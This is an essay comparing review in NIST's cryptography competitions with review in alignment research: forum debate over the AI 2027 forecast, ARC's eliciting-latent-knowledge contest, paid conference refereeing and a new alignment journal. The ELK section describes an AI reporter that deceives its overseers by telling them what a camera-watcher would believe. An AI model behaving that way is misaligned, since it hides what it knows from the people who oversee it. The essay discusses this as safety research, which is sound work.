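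In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had written the standard and promoted it. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST removed Dual EC from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and from the final version in 2015.

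At the hacker congress 35C3 in 2018, Bernstein and Tanja Lange contrasted AES and SHA-3, which came from NIST competitions, with Dual EC, which did not. A competition would probably have helped, since Dual EC was far slower than the other generators and rivals would have questioned its unexplained points. But the older SHA-2 hash functions also came from the NSA without a competition and remain secure, so the lack of one does not by itself make a standard insecure. Even without a competition, Dual EC's critics found the problem quickly and described it publicly, but NIST was under no obligation to answer them and had no deadline for a decision.

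### When rivals do the attacking

Many of the people who break candidates have entered the competition themselves. Ding, one of Rainbow's designers, helped break LUOV, a rival signature scheme that Beullens had helped design. Beullens then broke Rainbow, and he also designed MAYO, one of the nine schemes still in the new competition. Bernstein helped break four of the schemes that fell in the first round, while he was a designer of NTRU Prime, Classic McEliece and SPHINCS+.

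Rivalry gives capable people a reason to attack a scheme beyond the credit for breaking it, but it can also bias them. A designer gains from overstating the weaknesses of a competing scheme, and has less reason to look for an attack that would also damage their own. This bias matters little when someone publishes a program that recovers the key, because anyone can run it, but it matters more when the attack would take too much computation to run and exists only as an estimate.

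NIST's staff attack candidates too. Ray Perlner and two colleagues broke pqsigRM, and Perlner and Daniel Smith-Tone helped develop the algorithm that broke four schemes at once. But according to Bernstein, NIST announced an attack on the signature scheme pqNTRUSign, then admitted that it had no concrete attack and called this a clarification rather than a correction.

### The organiser's discretion

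Attacks rule out candidates but don't determine which of the unbroken ones should win. NIST considers security first, then cost and performance, then features such as simplicity, but does not publish the weight it gives to each. Bernstein complains that the 2019 report explained NIST's choices poorly and did not discuss the schemes NIST had dropped. A NIST talk named the broken schemes and two that were too inefficient, which left 17 eliminations unexplained. He also objects that NIST chose some designs partly for their "uniqueness and elegance", because outsiders cannot check such a judgement.

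Bernstein sued under the US freedom of information law to obtain internal NIST documents, some marked "not for public distribution". He quotes NIST as saying "We operate transparently. We've shown all our work." That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that it took a lawsuit to obtain the documents. But Bernstein is not a neutral critic either, because his own schemes were in the competition and NIST eliminated one of them, NTRU Prime, in 2022.

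NIST did not adopt his suggestions about how to report its choices. Its 2024 report on the new signature competition, by Alagic and colleagues, again gives reasons for keeping candidates rather than for dropping them, and repeats the sentence about uniqueness and elegance. In its defence, an agency that wants several different kinds of scheme must sometimes prefer a promising new idea to a safer scheme similar to one it already has, and it could not make that choice by formula.

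The organiser can also alter the winning design after the competition. In 2013 NIST proposed to standardise Keccak with lower security levels than those reviewed during the competition, which would have made it faster. The proposal came shortly before the Dual EC reports and alarmed many cryptographers, although Keccak's designers considered the levels safe. NIST dropped the proposal later that year.

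### A precise claim and an agreed test

Competitions work best when designers say exactly what an attacker should be unable to do. The designer of HILA5 claimed that it was safe even if an attacker could submit altered messages and see how the receiver responded. Bernstein, Lange and two colleagues disproved this claim by breaking HILA5 with fewer than 6,000 such queries. Other researchers presented the same type of attack on LEDAkem, but its designers had never claimed that it would resist such an attack, so the result did not count as a break. Without written claims, the designers of both schemes could have argued over what they had meant.

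Even when a claim is precise, people must agree on what counts as a failure. NIST set a threshold of 2¹⁴³ gates but didn't define which operations count as gates, and a large attack may spend most of its effort fetching data from memory. Beullens's 2020 attack on Rainbow needed an estimated 2¹²⁷ gates, below the threshold. The Rainbow team counted the operations differently, included memory access and concluded that its scheme still passed. The weekend attack settled the dispute because it needed so little computation that the scheme failed under any way of counting.

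A similar dispute concerns Kyber's smallest version. Its designers estimated that an attack would take 2¹⁵¹ gates, but their uncertainty extends down to 2¹³⁵. NIST added 20 to 40 bits of security, a factor of 2²⁰ to 2⁴⁰, to account for memory access. Bernstein objected that it had multiplied the figures for computation and memory access as if every operation involved fetching data from memory. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's project, told New Scientist in 2023 that NIST respected Bernstein's opinion but disagreed with his analysis. An attack needing 2¹³⁵ gates is still far beyond any computer, so the disagreement puts Kyber's users in no immediate danger. But it shows how much judgement is still needed to apply a rule that was supposed to settle such questions.

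Outsiders can help improve the criteria for judging candidates. Under NIST's definition, a signature scheme could count as secure even if an attacker could make a second valid signature for a message that someone had already signed. In the public thread *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates*, Mattsson argued that developers assume this is impossible and that NIST should require it to be. In 2026 he thanked NIST for stating that it would aim for the stricter definition in all general-purpose signatures, though NIST may have had other reasons for the change.

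A scheme that passes the agreed test is still not proven secure. A quarter of the schemes that survived the first round have since failed, and the rest could still fail. Users of Kyber have a record of which attacks people tried, how much computation each would take and which assumptions the security depends on. This record is possible only because an attack on Kyber either recovers the key with the stated amount of computation or doesn't. Reinhart and Rogoff's debt threshold had no such test, so the two sides could keep arguing about the weighting even when they had the spreadsheet.

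## Alignment research on web forums

NIST told cryptographers what counted as a successful attack on a candidate scheme and when the next eliminations would take place. Most alignment research has no such agreed test or timetable. Researchers often post an idea on a web forum, where anyone who finds it interesting or wrong can reply.

### A forum instead of a journal

The Alignment Forum opened to testers in July 2018 and launched on 29 October. It replaced agentfoundations.org, a highly technical discussion site that was hard to maintain and hard for newcomers to join. According to *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, alignment researchers had some needs that were "best met with a semi-private forum". The team behind LessWrong, a larger public forum on reasoning and AI, built the new site and still runs it.

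The founders said at the launch that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or a conference, but they now expected a forum to offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". *Welcome & FAQ!*, their updated guide from 2021, lists the advantages as "immediate publication, distributed rating of quality (i.e. “peer review”)" and posts that are easy to share. The distributed rating consists of votes, which add up to a score called karma.

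Only 50 to 100 members can post without review. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member, and the forum usually offers membership only after several existing members are excited by someone's work. Everyone else can post on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes the post to the forum. Since August 2021, they have also been able to submit work directly. The forum's administrators decide within three days and give at least a one-sentence reason for a rejection. The post is public on LessWrong during the review, and the administrators can see how members react to it.

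Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), by MIRI, one of the research institutes involved, explains that LessWrong shows two scores for each post, one combining votes from both sites and one counting only Alignment Forum karma. A post on the Alignment Forum has passed a stricter screen than a paper on ePrint, but the people who admitted it were deciding whether it belonged there and did not have to check its argument.

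### How much of the field depends on it

By the time of the 2021 guide, several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in just under three years. That is roughly two posts a day, with four or five comments each. Alignment researchers evidently comment far more than cryptographers, who rarely posted on ePrint's discussion forum before it closed.

These figures don't show what share of alignment research appears only on the forum. Many posts are summaries, questions or discussions of other people's plans. In a survey of 34 early users, informal discussion of research methods scored 4.1 out of 5 for interest, almost as high as new theory (4.4) and new machine-learning research (4.2). Some work also appears elsewhere. *Embedded Agency*, a series by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski that the forum published at its launch, later appeared on arXiv. When Jan Kirchner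 and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, they collected forum posts as well as arXiv papers. They found that researchers spread their ideas across many media to share them quickly, which made the field hard for newcomers to survey.

Conceptual research, which uses argument or mathematics to work out how advanced AI might behave and fail, relies most heavily on web forums. The 2021 guide lists three of the most highly rated posts and recommends four introductory series, all of them conceptual or strategic. A reader later complained that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, and a maintainer agreed that it needed updating.

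Empirical researchers, who run experiments on AI models, also post on the forum, but they can publish on arXiv and at machine-learning conferences as well. In August 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted an analysis of how a small neural network learns to add numbers on a clock face. An expanded version with more co-authors went on arXiv the following January and appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", one of the three highly rated posts, contains no experiments or theorems that a conference or mathematics journal could publish, and it has remained a forum post. Conceptual work therefore depends most on forum readers, and it is also the hardest to check because readers can't refute an essay by running a program.

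### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-documented case of forum review is of a forecast, whose data and code readers can examine. The review took place on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Both are more open than the Alignment Forum.

In April 2025 a small group, the AI Futures Project, released AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group did not think there were good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. The group published five research supplements and simulation code with the story. It said hundreds of people had reviewed the text, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, though some saw only parts. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

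A computational physicist who writes as titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but decided to respond as it kept spreading, including in a video with millions of views. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 19 June 2025) examines only one supplement, the timelines forecast that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote, and is almost as long as the supplement.

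The supplement forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The simpler of its two methods uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's 80% time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, and Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

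The forecasters gave a weight of roughly 40% to exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. They gave about the same weight to a faster curve, which they called superexponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. Infinitely many such doublings take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so on this curve the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

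A calculation with 2,000 working hours to the year, leaving out the rest of the model, shows how little the starting value matters:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed to reach ten years | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

On the faster curve, an AI that starts 60 billion times further behind arrives only eight months later. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026.

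titotal accepted that such a curve might be a fair approximation over a short period but wanted evidence for choosing this one. METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted closely. By 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

### Problems in the code

The model also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. It set the rate of progress in 2025 at about 1.1, meant as 10% faster than without AI, and let the rate rise as AI improved. When titotal ran the formula backwards, the rate kept falling in earlier years, when it should have settled at 1, the speed of researchers working without AI. The formula implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was between 3% and 30%.

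The forecasters preferred their second method, which began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. In their write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores and predicted that AI would match the best human result between early 2026 and early 2027. But titotal found that the simulation never used this curve and instead used dates that each forecaster had entered separately. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first called the write-up false for leaving these dates out, then found them in one of its tables, apologised and corrected the post.

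Lifland had read a draft of the critique to check it for factual errors. He posted a public reply on the EA Forum less than five hours after it appeared there, speaking for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, and offered titotal $500 under a programme that rewarded critics. The group published a longer answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, late in the year. Between them, the two replies dealt with the main objections as follows:

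| titotal's objection | The forecasters' answer |
|---|---|
| The faster curve has little evidence behind it | Rejected. They had explained it poorly, but it deserved more weight than the 45% they gave it |
| One argument for that curve, that companies now release models sooner after training, points the other way | Accepted, and the argument removed |
| The speed-up formula gives implausible results for past years | Accepted as largely due to a bug in the code |
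| The "exponential" case also grows faster than exponentially, because of the speed-ups | Accepted as a failure to explain |
| The simulation ignores the RE-Bench curve | They had adjusted the dates by judgement and should have said so |
| A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model | Accepted, with an apology |

Fixing the bug moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder about nine months later. The group also paid $500 to another critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's settings for the simpler method, all the fixes together, including a few small ones of the group's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters regard corrections of this size as normal in a young subject, but by the group's revised estimate, a reader who planned around the original median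 would have used a date more than two years too early.

They still disagree about the faster curve. With the original settings, the horizon would at one point grow from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. titotal asked what could cause this, since computing power and training data would hardly change in that time. Lifland argues that very long tasks depend mostly on a general ability to manage long projects, so an AI that can handle 1,000 years of work has little left to learn. He adds that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition. No experiment can settle this yet, because no AI has a horizon near 1,000 years.

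### Would a journal have caught the errors?

In *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), published on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen said the episode vindicated his long-held view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, "This is the peer! This is the review!" In his view the system had worked as intended, because the forecasters had published, an outsider had found mistakes and the forecasters had corrected them.

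A referee would probably have caught some of the errors. Adding up the doubling times shows that the faster curve becomes infinite on a fixed date. Testing a forecasting model on past years is also standard, and the forecasters admit that they had not done this before publishing. After they fixed the bug, the faster curve matched past horizons much better, which they attributed to luck.

But a referee could easily have missed that the RE-Bench curve had no effect, because noticing it required reading the code. Even people who read the code missed things. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger recalls going through the simulation before titotal did. The blogger distrusted the faster curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but didn't notice how strange it was and missed several other problems. In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, the blogger dynomight estimated that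 forming an opinion worth having on the dispute would take at least a couple of weeks, far longer than referees usually spend on a mathematics paper.

An editor might not have chosen titotal either, since titotal claims some familiarity with AI but no expertise in it. AI forecasting is a small field, so an editor looking for specialists could have ended up with people who had already seen the draft and liked it. Commenters on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, argued about how good the private feedback on the draft had been. One had the impression that an earlier forecast known as "bio anchors" had received better reviews.

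Mowshowitz's case is weaker on timing and on who judges the revisions. One reader replied that a journal would have obtained the criticism before publication, from people the authors had not picked, and that an editor would then have judged whether the revisions were good enough. In June Lifland put a revised model on the website without announcing it. titotal thought it left most of the objections unresolved, and nobody had the job of deciding who was right. By then the forecast had reached far more people than would read the critique.

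### Speed, and work without a venue

The critique appeared less than three months after the forecast, and readers could follow the argument as it developed, which they can seldom do in journals. Lifland first replied that the criticisms would not significantly move the group's overall median. He later edited the comment to say that they might, leaving the original claim visible. Another commenter proposed fixing the speed-up formula by dividing progress into a human part and an AI part and letting only the AI part grow.

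At the average pace of the leading economics journals, a forecast submitted in April 2025 would have been accepted in June 2027, a few months after the superhuman coder arrives in the story. But comparing the forum with economics journals favors the forum, since *IACR Communications in Cryptology* aims to decide on papers about as quickly as the forum produced the critique.

Defenders have a stronger argument when they say that forums accept work no journal would. AI 2027 combined a short story with simulations, and few editors would know who could review both. The Alignment Forum's guide invites researchers to post anything they might mention to a colleague in the lab, so they can share a half-formed idea and learn early if it is wrong. Gowers had a similar aim in his rules for Polymath1. This is a good reason to have a forum, but it doesn't show that finished work should stay there without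 further review.

### Attention, votes and standing

Critics complain that forum readers check whatever is famous and ignore the rest. titotal's account supports them, since the critique exists because the forecast became popular. Mowshowitz defends this arrangement and advises people who want peer review to earn it by attracting views. This makes some sense, and The Unjournal also favours influential papers. However, a forum post has no referee and may get no careful reader. The average of four or five comments per post doesn't show how many posts get none.

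A related complaint is that thorough checks are rare. The AI 2027 model was about 300 lines of public code, with a huge audience and a cash reward for criticism, yet a critique this detailed took more than two months to appear. Less famous posts presumably receive less scrutiny, though we can't tell how much less from one famous case. Mowshowitz replies that most other AI forecasts would fail the same examination sooner. That may be true, but his only evidence is his own experience, and flaws in other forecasts would not make forum review any more thorough.

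Another objection to the guide's phrase "distributed rating" is that people mistake votes for review. When Mowshowitz wrote, titotal's critique had 273 karma on LessWrong and 213 on the EA Forum. Those scores show that readers valued the post, but not how many of them had checked the algebra or opened the code. The blogger dynomight roughly recalls that everyone cheered when AI 2027 came out and then booed it when the critique appeared. If the same readers did both, their first reaction can't have rested on a careful check, though a study of who voted for both would be better evidence than one blogger's memory. Defenders can answer that the review happens in the comments and the votes only help people find them. The comments on this post did contain real review, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell such a post from one that people simply enjoyed.

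Forum research also has less standing with outsiders. Cowen's post is an example, and the AI Futures Project's popularity is a partial answer to it, since its members spoke at Harvard and OpenAI without a journal's approval. But an invitation to speak only shows interest, and academics may still want independent review before they rely on a result. Some critics ask for less than Cowen does. In a January 2026 clarification to their EA Forum post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a sceptic about AI risk says that peer review before publication isn't always necessary, but that results should "withstand wider scrutiny and replication". Some forum users want better standing too. In the comments on *An alignment journal*, the organisers of the planned Alignment Journal describe the journal as an attempt to connect LessWrong with wider scientific communities.

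## Attempts to add review to alignment research

Since 2021, alignment researchers have tried to get work checked more carefully than it usually is in forum comments. They have held a prize contest, reviewed old forum posts, paid referees for a conference's proceedings and started a journal. The contest was closest to how cryptographers work, because its organisers tried to break the ideas they received.

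### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, published a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to tell people what it knows. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the diamond through a camera, but a thief could put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI might know that the diamond is gone even though the camera shows nothing wrong, so the owners would like to ask it.

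One could train a "reporter" to answer questions from the AI's internal state, using questions whose answers people already know. But an honest reporter, which translates what the AI knows, would do no better in this training than a dishonest one, which works out what a person watching the camera would believe. The two disagree only when the camera fools people, and people can't supply correct training answers for those cases.

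ARC approached the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, the breaker describes a situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter, and the builder tries again. Typical exchanges go like this:

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train on questions that people can answer | The dishonest reporter also answers all of these correctly |
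| Give people AI assistants, so that they can answer harder questions | Some tampering may still be too subtle for people to understand |
| Favour the reporter that needs less computation | If the AI's picture of the world is very detailed, translating it may take longer than imitating a person |

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to act as builders, proposing methods for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so a breaker could defeat a proposal by describing a situation that might never arise in practice.

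ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and paid eight of them a total of $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Holden Karnofsky would have received another $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board. He estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem, and said he had come to understand the report well enough to nitpick it but had no solution he was excited about.

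ARC received 197 proposals before the contest closed in February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem or won the maximum prize of $50,000.

### Who decided what counted as a break

As in cryptanalysis, one failure was enough to defeat a proposal, even if the builder thought that failure unlikely. But Castryck and Decru broke SIKE with a program that anyone could run. ARC's counterexamples were descriptions of how a future AI might work internally, and other people could argue about whether they were plausible but could not test them.

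ARC also had more control over the outcome than NIST has in its competitions. It supplied counterexamples, judged whether they defeated a proposal, and chose the winners. One entrant submitted rough ideas and learned that ARC thought its existing counterexamples already defeated them. The entrant then posted the ideas in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals* and asked ARC to explain why. Entrants had little opportunity to attack one another's work, because ARC planned to release summaries of the proposals and their counterexamples only after the deadline. They also had little reason to, because the prizes were for proposals.

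This was a reasonable way to collect ideas from newcomers, but it could not have certified a solution. If a proposal had survived, the main evidence for it would have been that one small team had failed to think of a counterexample.

ARC later turned to more mathematical questions. Its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* is about how to estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until one finds a connection between them. ARC described this as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. If ARC can state such problems precisely, other people can prove or refute claims about them without first agreeing on which stories about future AI are plausible.

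### Reviewing posts after publication

Earlier in 2021, Shimi, Collman and Perret had tried reviewing posts already on the Alignment Forum to find out what peer review for alignment would look like (*Reviews for the Alignment Forum*). In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, Shimi asked readers which posts to choose (adamShimi, 2021). They first reviewed Daniel Kokotajlo's post about what people could build with a trillion times more computing power.

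Shimi hoped that people with polished work could eventually request a review and get a label on the post showing that it had passed. He also suggested giving reviewers tokens that they could spend on reviews of their own posts. Two years later, the forum still had no formal review process.

LessWrong has an annual review, in which users nominate, review and vote on posts that are at least a year old. In January 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, asked alignment researchers to use it to try out a better review process. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021. Habryka had hesitated to set up anything more official because people in the field agreed so little on what good work looked like.

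Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that adding review would help. He thought much alignment writing was confused or asserted its conclusions without arguing for them, but he didn't expect reviewers to do better than the authors. He predicted they would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worthwhile. In his view, comments on the two forums seldom dealt well with details, and most commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper.

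One reply to Shah was that reviewers don't have to be better than authors to catch their errors, as long as they make different ones themselves. Shah accepted the point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. He already gave researchers feedback in private, and guessed that writing it for the public would take ten times as much work. This may be why forum readers never see some good criticism.

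Some annual reviews have been thorough. One reviewer spent about eight hours on a paper about linear probes, which are simple tests for what information a model holds internally. Greiffenhagen's editors estimated roughly the same time for refereeing a mathematics paper. But the reviewer warned that the subject was outside their expertise, and half the time went on rereading the paper and earlier work. A review a year or more after publication comes too late for anyone who has already built on a mistake, though by then it is easier to judge whether the work mattered.

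### Paying referees for a conference

The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, tried a more conventional form of review. About 120 people attended the first conference in Berkeley in 2024, and the organisers then published nine papers from it. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) reports that this took more than eight months and should have taken two at most. The organisers randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so authors often reviewed work outside their expertise.

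For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it was favourable. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of what the paper adds and where it is weak. With an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, plus the abstract, reviewing a paper cost about $850.

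The abstracts are more informative than a bare acceptance. One paper at ODYSSEY modelled mathematically how general abilities might emerge as AI systems grow. Its reviewer, Rif Saurous, pointed out that nothing in the model learns, and that the paper doesn't explain why general abilities appear so suddenly once the system passes a certain size. Abram Demski's paper was about when an agent would choose to keep its own method of making decisions. Its reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that the proofs might seem anticlimactic, but thought the definition of a fair decision problem could be useful more widely. The organisers picked these examples to promote the format, so the average abstract may be less helpful.

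The organisers had feared arguments with authors over the wording, but there were few. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' responses. These response times can't show whether payment helped, because every reviewer got the same offer and the conference imposed a deadline. By April 2026 the organisers had not paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme.

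### The Alignment Journal

Several people involved in ILIAD later founded the Alignment Journal, which they announced in early 2026. Its managing editors are Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency. They first invited selected authors to submit, then opened submissions to everyone in October.

Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI agents. Christiano is one of seven advisers.

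The journal covers the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI systems. It asks for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Editors will reject the following without review:

- benchmark and dataset papers
- tests of what a model can do, or tends to do, that come without a theoretical advance
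- interpretability results that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- essays proposing a research agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

The journal also encourages authors to submit negative results, including refutations of published work, but has no plans yet to take replications of experiments.

Under these rules, the journal would probably have turned away the AI 2027 timelines forecast, which depended on METR's measurements and RE-Bench scores, so it would not have caught the mistakes that titotal found. It might accept an essay like Christiano's "What failure looks like", but only if the editors considered the argument precise enough.

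Authors must post a preprint under their own names, on arXiv or one of four other archives, before they submit, so reviewers know who wrote the paper. The journal makes an exception for types of paper that an archive doesn't allow, such as surveys that arXiv won't take before peer review. Authors may not publish the same work in another journal or conference, but the editors will consider a substantial extension of a conference paper.

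Reviewers are anonymous and their discussion is private during review, but *An alignment journal* sets out a plan to publish reviewers' names by default once a paper is accepted. The journal lists papers publicly while they are under review, and anyone may volunteer to review them, though an editor decides whether the volunteer is qualified. This keeps one of the forum's advantages, that the people most interested in a paper can offer to read it.

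Authors and reviewers may use AI tools, and the organisers have considered buying specialised AI reports at $30 to $50 a paper. Reviewers would see the AI report only after submitting their own reviews, so that it didn't influence them. Riedel expects that the editors can reject low-quality submissions by hand at first, whether or not AI wrote them.

### What a review would earn

In April 2026 Riedel, MacKinlay and three co-authors proposed a payment schedule in *An alignment journal*. One of them, David Reinstein, also founded The Unjournal. For a 20-page paper, the schedule works out as follows:

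| Part of the payment | Standard review, within three weeks | Excellent review, within two weeks, plus the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| $100, plus $20 a page | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling of that amount for an excellent review | | $500 |
| $100 for each week before the four-week deadline | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

If the standard review took eight to ten hours, the reviewer would earn $60 to $75 an hour. The organisers thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers, three and a half times the cost at ODYSSEY. Other venues pay less. The *Journal of Finance* pays $250 for a timely, high-quality report, according to the American Finance Association's *Referee Honoraria*. The Unjournal offers $100 to $300, plus another $100 for promptness, according to its *For prospective evaluators*.

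One drawback of paying by the page is that an editor with a fixed budget would have a reason to prefer short papers. The organisers consider this fair because long papers take more of a reviewer's time. They said they would change or drop the scheme if it had bad effects.

It isn't clear how much of the schedule they adopted. On its home page on 22 October, the Alignment Journal promised only that reviewers are paid, "with a bonus for being early", and that every published paper comes with a review summary, its new name for the reviewer abstract. It gave no amounts and did not mention extra pay for excellent reviews, so the sums in the table are a proposal, and reviewers may receive something different.

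### Objections to the journal

The organisers acknowledged that payment creates conflicts of interest. If editors decide which reviews are excellent, they might reward their friends, and reviewers might suspect that a favourable review would earn them more. Outsiders might also see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some reviewers, including many who work for governments, may not accept payment. The organisers plan to let them direct the money to a charity, but admit that this is a weaker incentive.

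AI companies could also influence what the journal publishes. One reader asked what would happen if they offered money, hoping to make tests of AI capabilities more prestigious. An organiser thought the risk of bias outweighed the value of such funding, but was willing to consider donations from individual employees. Two charitable funds supplied money for the first year, and NTT Research, Riedel's employer, gave help in kind. However, some of the people in charge also work for AI companies. Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and the adviser Jacob Tsimerman works at OpenAI. An adviser may agree to act as an ombudsman and hear authors' complaints about the editors, though an ombudsman from outside the journal would be more reassuring.

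Some researchers object to peer review itself as gatekeeping. In the comments on *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, Shimi's proposal from January 2021, a physicist recalled that the only useful referee comment had pointed out a typo in an equation, while the rest had been about whether the work deserved to be published. The Alignment Journal names papers under review, so readers can work out which ones it later rejected. This may discourage authors from fields that keep rejections private, though the organisers said most feedback on the idea had been positive.

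Other commenters on Shimi's proposal worried that a specialist journal would isolate alignment researchers from the rest of the AI field, and that it wouldn't help their careers if nobody respected it. One had heard colleagues dismiss papers because they appeared in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence. Another advised waiting until more alignment researchers had secure posts at leading universities. The new journal's editors have stronger academic credentials than Shimi could count on in 2021, and Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026. Even with a distinguished board, though, the journal will need to publish good papers before it has a good reputation.

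Philosophical work is harder to accommodate. When the organisers announced the journal, a reader argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would accept speculative work that was unclear even to its author. An organiser replied that publishing in fields with less objective standards is risky for a new technical journal, because seeming even slightly soft could hurt it, but conceded that there is no point in a journal that excludes the work that matters. The published scope welcomes moral philosophy, but the demand for precision probably rules out the exploratory writing the reader had in mind, which will stay on the forums.

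### Four papers under review

On 22 October the Alignment Journal listed four submissions and no decisions:

| Paper | Reviewers found |
|---|---|
| "Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents" | 0 of 2 |
| "Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment" | 0 of 2 |
| "General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity" | 1 of 2 |
| "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review" | 2 of 3 |

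The first three papers are mainly mathematical. The first, for example, proves when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if no single reviewer is trustworthy. A referee can check such a proof step by step. The fourth is a survey of the limitations of methods for controlling superintelligent AI, so its referees will have to rely more on judgement.

The journal had filled three of its nine reviewer places, but submissions had only just opened to everyone, so this is little evidence of whether payment attracts reviewers. The organisers hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. They have promised to release figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue the journal only if researchers find it useful.
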